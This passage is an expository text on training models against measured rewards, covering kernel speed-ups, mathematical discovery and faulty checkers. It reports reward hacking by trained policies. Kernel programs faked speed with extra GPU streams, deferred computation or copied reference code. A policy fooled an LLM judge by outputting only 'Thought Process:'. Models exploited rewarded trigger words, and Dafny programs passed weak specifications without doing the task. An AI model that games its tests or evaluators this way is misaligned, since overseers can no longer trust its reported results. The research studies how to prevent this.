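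The algorithm needs no separate test of validity, because if the tensor reaches zero, the subtracted patterns add up exactly to the starting tensor. This is an algebraic identity, so the algorithm works for all matrices. Restricting the lists to whole numbers, such as those from −2 to 2, avoids rounding errors.

The game is hard, with more than $10^{12}$ possible moves at each step for most sizes of interest. To help the network get started, Fawzi and colleagues also trained it on five million examples made by choosing random moves and adding up their patterns. AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, compared with 49 when Strassen's method is applied twice. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the count for multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76.

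### Timing the algorithm on a real chip

The number of multiplications is only a rough guide to running time, which also depends on additions, memory traffic and the compiler. In a further experiment, Fawzi and colleagues therefore gave AlphaTensor an extra reward at the end of each successful game, equal to the negative of the measured running time multiplied by a weight. They trained it separately for two chips, an Nvidia V100 graphics processor (GPU) and Google's TPU v2, and timed each algorithm on 8,192 × 8,192 matrices.

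On the GPU, the resulting algorithm was 8.5% faster than standard multiplication, compared with 4.3% for Strassen's method applied twice. On the TPU, the resulting algorithm was 10.3% faster and Strassen's method 6.6%. Each algorithm gained less on the chip it was not optimized for, only 2.8% in one case and 4.4% in the other.

The new algorithms had the same theoretical complexity as Strassen's method applied twice, so a reward for fewer multiplications could not have scored them higher. They used more additions, but in a form that the compiler could merge efficiently. The measured runtime reflected the effects of the chip and the compiler, which the mathematics of the game left out.

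AlphaDev, also from Google DeepMind, likewise treats the search for faster sorting algorithms as a single-player game (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023, *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*). Each move adds an instruction to a program in assembly language, which is close to what the processor executes, and the reward depends on whether the program sorts its test inputs correctly and how fast it is. The measured gain depends heavily on which inputs are timed. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, reports that sorting in a widely used C++ library became up to 70% faster for short sequences, but about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000 elements.

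### Validity first, then speed

AlphaTensor's timing reward applies only after the player has reached a correct algorithm. If a reward instead adds points for correctness and speed, a fast wrong program can score higher than a slower correct one.

Suppose a policy writes three programs for the same task. Program A is correct and runs 1.5 times as fast as the existing code. Program B is correct and as fast as the existing code. Program C returns zeros without doing the calculation, fails every test and runs 20 times as fast as the existing code. One reward gives 10 points for correctness and adds the speed-up for every program. Another gives the speed-up to correct programs and zero to all others. The table shows both rewards and the GRPO advantages they produce.

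| Program | Weighted sum | Advantage | Hard condition | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, 1.5× | 11.5 | −0.65 | 1.5 | +1.07 |
| B: correct, 1× | 11.0 | −0.77 | 1.0 | +0.27 |
| C: wrong, 20× | 20.0 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.34 |

Under the weighted sum, training makes both correct programs less likely and the useless one more likely. Giving 100 points for correctness would fix this example, but a program that does nothing might run 1,000 times as fast as one that does the work. No fixed number of points is enough unless the speed score is capped. The hard condition works however fast the program runs, as long as the tests catch the error.

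Test-based rewards usually follow this pattern, with some refinements. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) gives a fixed penalty to programs that do not compile. Programs that give wrong outputs get a penalty based on the share of tests they pass, and only those that pass every test get a score for speed. This score is logarithmic and capped at a 16-fold speed-up so that a few extreme measurements cannot dominate training.

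A hard condition brings back the sparse-reward problem if the policy rarely writes a valid program. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by training a language model on correct programs from other models, then on its own programs that ran and gave the right outputs, and only then adding a reward for speed.

### Faster GPU kernels and an exploited timer

CUDA-L1 writes kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a GPU, using Nvidia's CUDA platform. Kernels suit this kind of training because a faster one saves money every time it runs, and a standard implementation usually exists for comparison. Li and colleagues used KernelBench, a collection of 250 kernel-writing tasks, and set the reward to the standard program's running time divided by the new program's.

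Running times vary between runs of the same program, and a policy rewarded for speed would also learn from that noise. Li and colleagues gave each test its own GPU and ran the old and new programs in random order for 30 minutes. They divided the measurements into seven batches, took the median of the batch averages and discarded results where the batches disagreed too much. If the new program appeared more than three times as fast, they timed it again on another GPU. They also checked correctness on 1,000 random inputs, because they found the five used in earlier work insufficient.

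The final programs were on average 3.12 times as fast as the standard ones. The median speedup was only 1.42 times, so a few very large gains account for much of the average. In one of these, the standard code did a full matrix multiplication where scaling each row was enough, and the replacement ran 64 times as fast. The median speedup was 1.20 times over a stronger baseline that uses Nvidia's CUDA Graphs to reduce overhead.

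The first two training stages, which had no reward for speed, reached an average of 1.36. Adding ordinary GRPO with the speed reward raised this to 2.41. The full method used the speed reward for updates and also showed the model earlier programs with their scores in the prompt, which raised the average to 3.12.

An early version of the experiment appeared to do far better, with an overall speed-up of 18 times, but the timing was wrong. A GPU accepts work through queues called streams, and KernelBench timed only the main one. In 82 of the 250 tasks, the model's program moved work onto extra streams it had created, and the timer stopped while those were still running. The outputs could still be correct by the time the tests checked them, so these programs could satisfy the hard condition despite the false timing.

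Li and colleagues report that changing the prompt was not enough to solve the problem. They also changed the timer so that the main stream had to wait for all the others before recording the end time. The corrected measurement includes the work done on every stream.

Users of the released code found another timing exploit. Some programs returned an object that looked like the result but did not calculate its values until the correctness test read them, after the clock had stopped. Li and colleagues then required the output to be an ordinary tensor with its data already in memory before the timer could stop. During training, they also had a second model inspect programs whose reward jumped, and they limited how much any single high score could influence the update.

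A program can also earn a speed reward without being any faster. *Kevin* (2025), another project on training models to write kernels, describes programs that copied the standard implementation and were rewarded as correct answers running at 1.0 times the original speed. Others included a faulty new kernel and used the standard one when it failed. The developers responded by giving zero reward to any program containing certain library calls or keywords. This stops the copying, but it may also reject legitimate programs that contain them.

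### Selecting programs without training the model

Measured scores can improve programs even if they never change the model that writes them. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AlphaEvolve*, works this way. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

1. It takes some earlier programs and their scores from a database and puts them in a prompt.
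2. A Gemini language model proposes a change to one of the programs.
3. The evaluation function runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The database stores promising programs for use in later prompts.

The Gemini models' weights don't change during this search; only the programs in the prompt improve. Selection plays the role of the policy gradient, and it can also put validity first. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a process where only correct programs with high scores return to the database.

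AlphaEvolve approached AlphaTensor's problem differently, by evolving a program that searches for matrix multiplication methods. The evaluation rounded each method's coefficients to the nearest integer or half-integer, so that an approximate solution could not pass as an exact one. One of the resulting methods multiplies 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, where the previous best was 49. Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

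### Training on one open problem

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) combined this kind of search with weight updates in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains a language model on a single open problem while the model tries to solve it. The reward for a kernel is inversely proportional to its running time, or zero if the kernel fails its correctness tests or takes too long. Each run has 50 training steps with 512 attempts per step and costs about $500. Many attempts start from earlier solutions, and the search favors good ones and those it has rarely tried.

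Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for a policy with a high average reward. For a discovery, only the best solution matters, and the developer can throw the policy away afterwards. TTT-Discover therefore gives much more weight to the highest rewards in a group. Leaving aside a KL penalty, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\text{mean of } e^{\beta R}} - 1$$

where $R_i$ is the reward and $\beta$ controls how strongly the update favours the best. Suppose four kernels earn 0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2. GRPO gives them advantages of about −1.71, +0.43, +0.43 and +0.85, so it reinforces the two ordinary kernels along with the best one. With $\beta = 10$, the formula above gives about −1.00, −0.57, −0.57 and +2.15, and only the best kernel becomes more likely. A large $\beta$ makes early training unstable, so TTT-Discover adjusts it during the run.

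Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the method on kernels and on mathematical problems with a numerical score. One of these, which Paul Erdős posed in 1955, involves splitting the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size and subtracting each number in the second set from each number in the first. The aim is to choose the sets so that the most common difference occurs as few times as possible relative to n. A suitable step function proves an upper bound on the lowest achievable ratio, and a short calculation can check that bound.

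The table compares TTT-Discover with the best human result, AlphaEvolve, and the best of 25,600 attempts by the same language model without training. TriMul is an operation used to predict protein structures, and its times are in microseconds. The autocorrelation problem, also about step functions, is the only one where a higher score is better.

| Problem | Best human | AlphaEvolve | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
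|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| TriMul on an H100 GPU | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| TriMul on an A100 GPU | 4,532 | – | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| Second autocorrelation | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |

On the Erdős problem, repeated sampling alone beat AlphaEvolve's bound, so TTT-Discover's lead over AlphaEvolve is not all due to training. On the kernels, TTT-Discover beat the best human entry, while sampling alone did not come close to it. Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the weights, because TTT-Discover also built on earlier solutions and the sampling baseline did not. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, reuses solutions without training and reached 0.380965 on the Erdős problem, but a limit on text length cut off many of its attempts.

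Training on a measured score did not always lead to a discovery. TTT-Discover fell short of AlphaEvolve on the second autocorrelation problem and only matched the best known results for packing circles into a square. In another kernel competition, its programs were not significantly faster than the best human entry. That competition used an AMD chip, but training used an Nvidia chip because the AMD chip was not available at scale.

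The TriMul kernels, by contrast, beat the best human entries on three other chips as well as the H100, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues timed them only on the H100 during training. The kernels save time mainly by merging steps to reduce memory traffic, which probably helps on all four chips. AlphaTensor's gains depended more on the particular hardware.

The competition's organizers reviewed the TriMul kernels and found that they stored some values at reduced precision. The rules allowed this, but the organizers warned that it could cause numerical instability in full-scale use. The reward measured speed within a stated error tolerance, and users may also need numerical stability.

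*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), a later variant, reduces the computation needed for learning during the search by training only a small model that suggests high-level changes. It leaves the much larger model that writes the solutions unchanged.

### Mathematics without a measurement

A score on the Erdős problem measures progress on a question that mathematicians already considered worth asking, while a running time measures practical use. Most theorems have neither a running time nor a record to beat, so a model that invents its own theorems needs another way to judge which are useful.

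John von Neumann described a similar danger for human mathematicians in his 1947 essay "The Mathematician". He argued that much of the best mathematics began with problems from the natural sciences. He warned that a field that moves far from such sources may follow the path of least resistance and become "a disorganized mass of details and complexities". This could happen even if every theorem in the field passed a proof checker.

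One reply to him comes from number theory, where a reward for measured usefulness would have given one theorem nothing for two centuries. Leonhard Euler published the theorem, which concerns the remainders of powers, in 1763 with no practical application in view. In 1940 the number theorist G. H. Hardy could still write that nobody had found a warlike use for his subject. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman based the RSA encryption system on Euler's theorem, and RSA went on to protect a large share of internet traffic.

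One success of this kind does not show that most remote mathematics eventually becomes useful, and theorems that were never applied get less attention. Von Neumann also made an exception for fields that stay close to more empirical subjects or are led by people with unusually good taste. Euler had that taste, which helps identify the theorems worth proving in a way that a proof checker or a timer cannot.

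## When the checker makes mistakes

Lean's proof-checking core almost never accepts an invalid proof, but most other checkers are less reliable. A program that compares final answers may reject 0.5 because the answer key has 1/2. A test suite may miss a bug, and a language model used as a judge may approve a wrong answer. A faulty checker's verdicts still contain some information about correctness, so the external signal is only partly lost.

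### Two error rates and the factor J

A checker's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts and rewards, and its false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct outputs that it rejects.

Both rates vary widely. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based comparison of answers rejected 10.4% of the correct ones and accepted no incorrect ones, while a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of the incorrect answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. Settings also matter, as four configurations of widely used answer checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers mathematically identical to the key.

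The two rates combine into one number that measures how much signal remains. Let $s$ be the share of the policy's outputs that are really correct. The checker accepts a correct output with probability $1-\text{FNR}$ and an incorrect one with probability FPR, so the average reward is

$$s\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-s)\,\text{FPR} = \text{FPR} + J s, \qquad J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

The FPR term on the right does not depend on the policy, and subtracting the group average removes it. The remaining term is the true success rate multiplied by $J$. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the average update is therefore $J$ times the update from a perfect checker. With the division, the gap between the average advantages of correct and incorrect outputs is $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. These results assume that the errors are random, meaning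 that the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is correct.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the policy proves a theorem in 25% of its attempts. In large groups, the average advantages are:

| FPR | FNR | J | Correct proof | Incorrect proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | +1.08 | −0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.30 | +0.10 |

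With $J = 0.7$, a group of eight attempts contains on average two correct proofs and six incorrect ones. The checker accepts an average of 1.8 of the correct proofs and 1.2 of the incorrect ones, so two in five accepted proofs are wrong. Training still moves in the right direction because the checker is 4.5 times as likely to accept a correct proof as an incorrect one.

With $J = 0$, correct and incorrect proofs are equally likely to pass, so the verdict carries no information about correctness. Rewards unrelated to the output are one example. Individual groups still produce updates, but these cancel out on average. With $J = -0.2$, incorrect proofs pass more often than correct ones, and training makes them more common. The verdicts still carry information, since anyone who knew this could reverse them all and have a checker with $J = +0.2$.

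### Slower learning, drift and learning in the wrong direction

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what these average updates do over a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, the policy gives a correct or an incorrect answer to a problem, and $p$ is the probability of an incorrect one. Under GRPO with small updates, $p$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

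where $\eta$ is the learning rate. One factor of $p(1-p)$ comes from the policy gradient, and the other from converting a change in the policy's internal score into a change in probability. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive or zero, so the sign of $J$ alone decides the direction. Above zero, errors die out. At zero, the policy only drifts. Below zero, errors take over.

The size of $J$ affects only the speed of training, so in this model noisy training ends at the same accuracy as clean training. At $J = 0.5$, it takes roughly twice as many steps. With a KL penalty, the success rate instead settles at an intermediate value, above the reference policy's when $J$ is positive and below it when $J$ is negative. Gupta and Joshi point out that this value depends on $J$, so longer training may not recover the accuracy lost to noise.

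Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python programming problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on about 10,000 problems with groups of eight rollouts and no KL penalty. They treated a test suite's verdicts as correct and reversed some of them at random. The table shows the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8%.

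| J | FPR | FNR | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

All three directions match the prediction. At $J = -0.1$ the model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems, although the checker was only slightly worse than chance. Part of that fall may have occurred because overlong outputs automatically received zero reward, which could have pushed $J$ further down as the model deteriorated. Every run stopped after 1,410 steps, so it's unclear whether noisy training would eventually catch up.

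Of the two checkers with $J = 0.3$, the one that rejected 70% of correct programs did better than the one that accepted 70% of incorrect ones. At a success rate of 12.8%, every program the strict checker accepts is correct, compared with about 17% of those the lenient one accepts. GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives extra weight to the strict checker's rare acceptances. The equation predicts the opposite order late in training, when nearly all outputs are correct and false negatives are the main source of noise, but these runs never came close to that stage.

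### How much random error a policy can tolerate

Larger experiments show that some models tolerate many random errors. Gupta and Joshi report a study by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B started at 4.82% on MATH-500 and reached 75.85% with clean rewards. When the experimenters flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, so that wrong answers earned the reward and right answers did not, the model still reached 72.02%. Flipping 40% of the verdicts on both right and wrong answers gives $J = 0.2$. The model learned nothing when 50% were flipped, which makes $J$ zero.

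Another model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed under the same treatment, with rewards flipped on 30% of the questions, even though $J$ was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In other experiments that the survey covers, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending heavily on the model. Some of that loss may come from the training setup, which left out the clipping step. So a positive $J$ does not guarantee that a particular model will learn well.

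How the errors are distributed within groups also matters. In one of the surveyed studies, flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation score within 2 points of the clean run, but flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One possible reason is the way GRPO computes advantages. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct, flipping every reward still leaves them equal, so there is no update. Flipping only one gives that rollout an advantage of −2.65, which trains the policy to avoid a correct answer.

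### Errors that the policy can trigger

Random errors are the mildest kind, because the policy can't make them more likely. Real checkers tend to make systematic errors, which depend on some property of the output, such as its format or a particular word. If the policy can produce that property, it can learn to cause the error.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using decimal arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which an exact checker is easy to write. They added one type of error at a time to the checker and trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps. They then measured true accuracy on 500 new problems, allowing one attempt per problem.

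| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
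| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

For Qwen, random errors mostly delayed learning and lowered final accuracy by at most 3.4 points. When the word "python" alone wrongly triggered a reward, Qwen's accuracy ended at 0.6%, far below where it started. OLMo followed the same pattern, but random errors lowered its accuracy more, especially when the checker rejected half of its right answers.

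The initial error rate is a poor predictor of this. If few outputs contain the trigger word at first, the FPR is low and $J$ is close to 1. But if ordinary attempts solve a problem one time in five and attempts containing the trigger are always rewarded, training favours the trigger. As it spreads, the FPR climbs towards 1 and $J$ falls towards zero. Once every rollout contains the trigger, all the rewards are equal and the updates stop. With the checker that accepted near misses, the FPR was almost 1 by about step 50.

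Whether accuracy stalls or collapses depends on what the policy writes along with the trigger. After "Certainly", the models mostly did the arithmetic as usual. In the "python" runs, the reward reinforced a whole style of answering in which the arithmetic was wrong. The models wrote something resembling Python code, followed by a made-up output. On the problem above, one such answer was −33.054, while the correct result is 79.637.

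Egashira and colleagues measure this association with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that an exact checker would give to the outputs containing the trigger. A positive value means that these outputs are correct more often than others. They trained separate models with dozens of three-word triggers, including these four:

| Rewarded phrase | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
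|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

When the checker mistakenly rewards a phrase that tends to accompany correct answers, the phrase spreads and accuracy stalls. Rewarding a phrase that tends to accompany wrong answers does severe damage if the phrase is common at the start, but a rare phrase may die out. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was less than half as common, and the model rewarded for it learned correct arithmetic without using the phrase.

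Another experiment tests more directly whether the kind of error matters apart from its rate. The checker that accepted near misses had accepted them both above and below the right answer. When Egashira and colleagues made it accept them on only one side, it made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that accepting near misses on only one side pushes the policy towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

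A high false negative rate (FNR) can also be nearly harmless. In another test, the checker rejected every answer in English, so the FNR started close to 1. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo wrote text that the language detector misclassified. Both policies could avoid the false negatives while still answering correctly, and learning was only delayed.

The triggers were artificial and the task was simple, but the main pattern appeared across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and in a 32-billion-parameter model. However, it depended on the starting policy. An instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty checker did not harm it. The same model collapsed under most of the near-miss checkers, which had only caused a plateau in the other two models. When the "python" error occurred only half the time, the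 policies stopped exploiting it, and training was almost normal.

### A judging model's mistake that took over training

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found an error of this kind by accident and describe it in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received each question with a reference answer and the 7B model's output, and decided whether the output matched the reference. During training, the outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

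Zhao and colleagues gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. For 94.26% of them, its entire output was "Thought Process:", and nearly all the other outputs were similar openings with no solution. The judge rated about 90% of these outputs correct, and a developer watching only the training reward would have thought the training had succeeded.

The policy exploited the judge even though the judge had a reference answer. The run also used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, but the policy moved far from its starting point. A penalty that small cannot prevent this when one short phrase earns the reward on most questions.

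A policy does not always learn to exploit a checker's errors. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy trained on mathematics with a judging model collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly into empty outputs. The runs differed only in their random seed, so chance probably affected whether the policy sampled rewarded empty outputs often enough to reinforce them.

Zhao and colleagues trained new judges on 20,000 additional examples in which a solution stopped after its first sentence and the correct verdict was "no". These judges rejected almost all empty openings, including phrases not in the training examples, and agreed with human verdicts about as well as before. But Zhao and colleagues tested them on fixed sets of outputs. During training, the policy's outputs keep changing and may trigger judging errors that no fixed set would reveal.

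The checker's error rates can change for the same reason. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without access to reference answers that rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. An error rate measured before training may therefore be badly out of date by the end.

### Weak tests that did little damage

Incomplete test suites also accept wrong programs, but the policy may have no general way to exploit the gaps. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines this with MBPP, a set of short Python tasks whose original tests miss some errors. About 8.8% of rollouts were rewarded but would have failed a more thorough suite, and close to half of these contained real bugs.

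Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. The share of false positives did not grow over 800 steps. On average, the tests still separated correct programs from incorrect ones, so $J$ was positive. Each gap in the tests was also specific to a particular task, so an incorrect program that passed the tests for one task was unlikely to help with the next, whereas "Thought Process:" worked on almost any question.

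The average can hide problems in individual tasks, however. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* finds that the real bugs are concentrated in certain tasks, which a developer could identify by inspecting the tests beforehand. On those tasks, training may keep rewarding the same wrong program even while overall accuracy stays steady. The flaw in the speed rewards described earlier affected many tasks, because one timing error could make unrelated kernels appear fast.

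### What Lean's verdict leaves out

In formal mathematics, the checker itself can be right and the reward still wrong, because Lean checks only the formal statement and not the problem behind it. Suppose somebody wants to formalize the fact that if a number lies strictly between 0 and 1, then its square is smaller than the number itself. The fact concerns real numbers, but the translation uses `Nat`, the type of natural numbers:

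```lean
theorem square_smaller (x : Nat) (h0 : 0 < x) (h1 : x < 1) :
    x * x < x := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

No natural number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the two hypotheses contradict each other. The theorem is vacuous: it is true only because nothing satisfies its assumptions. The command `exfalso` replaces the goal with a contradiction, and `omega`, an automatic procedure for whole-number arithmetic, derives one from `h0` and `h1`. The same two commands would prove x × x = 7 from these hypotheses. Lean correctly accepts the proof, but its acceptance is a false positive as evidence about the intended problem.

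Mistranslation can also produce false negatives. If the formal statement leaves out a necessary hypothesis, it may be false, in which case even a policy that could solve the original problem can't earn the reward for a proof. AlphaProof can still train on such a statement by proving its negation, but that does not help a user who wants to know whether the original problem has been solved.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used collections of Lean problems, including modified versions in circulation. Their automatic checks produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 were mechanically confirmed defects, such as a counterexample to the statement, a vacuous theorem or an unsound axiom. The rest include warnings that someone still has to examine. The audit also documents missing hypotheses and translations that are incomplete or simplify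 the problem. Results on corrected subsets showed that the defects had raised some provers' reported scores and lowered others.

Weak formal specifications can distort training as well as evaluation. In Tan's first attempt to train a model on Dafny programs, the verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of the gain came from programs that satisfied the specification without doing the intended task. For example, if a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and Dafny's proof of this is valid. Tan therefore removed the weakly specified tasks before the later training run described above.

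Lean can help find some of these defects. If the hypotheses contradict each other, a prover may be able to derive a contradiction from them alone, and if the statement is false, it may be able to prove the negation. Either proof confirms a defect, but failing to find one does not show that the statement is sound, because the proof may be hard to find. A statement can also be consistent, true and non-trivial but still express a different problem from the one intended.

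No proof can rule out that last kind of error, because the original problem is in ordinary language, so someone has to compare the two versions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues supply prompts that ask a language model to flag possible mismatches. They designed the prompts to miss as few mismatches as possible, which leaves people with more false alarms to sort through. They also propose standards for releasing new collections. But using a model to judge translations brings back the errors that judging models make. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translated answers into Lean before trying to prove them, and only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct.

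Careful human translation is slow. Tan gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a Lean project to verify a theorem from Peter Scholze's recent research. Expert mathematicians needed a month to translate the statement of its key intermediate theorem, before they started on the proof.

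## Rewards that carry no information: constant and random

A checker that accepts everything and a checker that accepts outputs at random both have J = 0, but they affect training differently. The first gives every output the same reward, so no output has an advantage over another. The second creates advantages that are unrelated to the outputs.

### A constant reward

Under GRPO, a constant reward leaves the policy unchanged, just as a group does when all eight proofs fail. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) included a control run in which every output received a reward of 0, and the model learned nothing.

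This result depends on subtracting the group average. Without it, a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for every output makes whatever it samples more likely. These updates cancel on average but not within a single batch, so the policy still changes.

With a KL penalty, the best policy under a constant reward is the reference policy. If training starts there, the penalty is already zero and the policy doesn't change. If earlier training has moved the policy away, the penalty pulls it back. Suppose a working checker has raised the acceptance rate for a theorem from 25% to 71%, as in the earlier example with $b = 0.5$, and then breaks and accepts everything. The best policy is now the reference policy, which succeeds 25% of the time, so further training undoes the improvement. The text stays readable, though, and training can resume once somebody repairs the checker.

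### A constant reward with an entropy bonus

An entropy bonus pulls the policy away from whatever it prefers. If each output has its own adjustable score, as in the earlier four-proof example, the gradient of the entropy for output $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = -\pi_i\,(\log \pi_i + H)$$

If a policy gives one output 97% of the probability and three others 1% each, the gradient is −0.133 for the likely output and +0.044 for each of the others. With a constant reward, nothing opposes this gradient, and the probabilities shift until all four outputs are equally likely.

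For a language model, the end point is a uniform choice among all tokens at every step. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token has a probability of $10^{-5}$, so the policy writes any given 20-token proof with probability $10^{-100}$. Even if a theorem had a trillion different 20-token proofs, the chance of writing one of them would be $10^{-88}$. A computer checking a billion outputs per second since the Big Bang would have checked about $4 \times 10^{26}$ outputs. Restoring a perfect checker would not help, because the policy would almost certainly never write a correct proof for it to reward.

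A KL penalty limits the damage, but only if it is strong enough. With an entropy bonus of weight $a$, a KL penalty of weight $b$ and a constant reward, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,b/(a+b)}$$

This is a flattened version of the reference policy. Suppose that at each step the reference policy gives 97% probability to one sensible token and spreads the other 3% evenly over the remaining 99,999. The table shows the best policy for different weights.

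| Entropy weight ÷ KL weight | Sensible token | 20 sensible tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 10% |
| 1 | 1.8% | about $10^{-35}$ |
| No KL penalty | 0.001% | $10^{-100}$ |

Equal weights already produce gibberish, because there are so many bad tokens that small increases for each add up to most of the probability. A real model spreads the remaining 3% less evenly, which would change the figures. The table also describes optima, whereas a short run with a small bonus may only make the policy slightly more varied. The same imbalance causes trouble even when the reward is informative. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by Shen that attributes the limited benefit of entropy bonuses in RLVR to the vast number of possible responses and the scarcity of good ones.

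### A random reward and a wandering policy

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that a reward decided by a coin toss carries no information about correctness. They compare two training runs that use the same random draws but different definitions of a correct answer. Neither the rewards nor the updates depend on the definition, so the two runs are identical at every step.

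The policy still moves. Take a policy that gives answer A with probability $p$ and answer B with probability $1-p$, and let $z = \log(p/(1-p))$ be the log-odds of A. Each update uses one answer and a random advantage of +1 or −1. With learning rate $\eta$, writing A changes $z$ by $\pm\eta(1-p)$, and writing B changes it by $\pm\eta p$. The signs are equally likely, so the average change is zero. The average squared change is

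$$\eta^2\left[p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2\right] = \eta^2\,p(1-p)$$

A typical step on the log-odds is therefore $\eta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is $0.5\eta$ at $p = 0.5$ and about $0.1\eta$ at $p = 0.99$. The resulting change in probability shrinks even more, because near certainty a given change in log-odds barely affects the probability. At $p = 0.99$, it is about 127 times smaller than at $p = 0.5$.

Here is one possible path. It uses $\eta = 2$, far larger than in real training, so that the movement is visible within a few steps.

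| Step | Answer written | Advantage | Change in log-odds | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 0.50 |
| 1 | A | +1 | +1.00 | 0.73 |
| 2 | A | +1 | +0.54 | 0.82 |
| 3 | A | −1 | −0.35 | 0.77 |
| 4 | B | −1 | +1.53 | 0.94 |
| 5 | A | +1 | +0.12 | 0.94 |
| 6 | A | −1 | −0.11 | 0.94 |
| 7 | A | −1 | −0.12 | 0.93 |
| 8 | B | +1 | −1.86 | 0.68 |

In steps 5 to 7 the policy hardly moves, even though two of the three rewards go against A. It can't change much until it writes answer B, which it seldom does when it is nearly certain of A. With small steps, the policy always returns to the middle eventually, but it spends a growing share of its time almost certain of one answer or the other.

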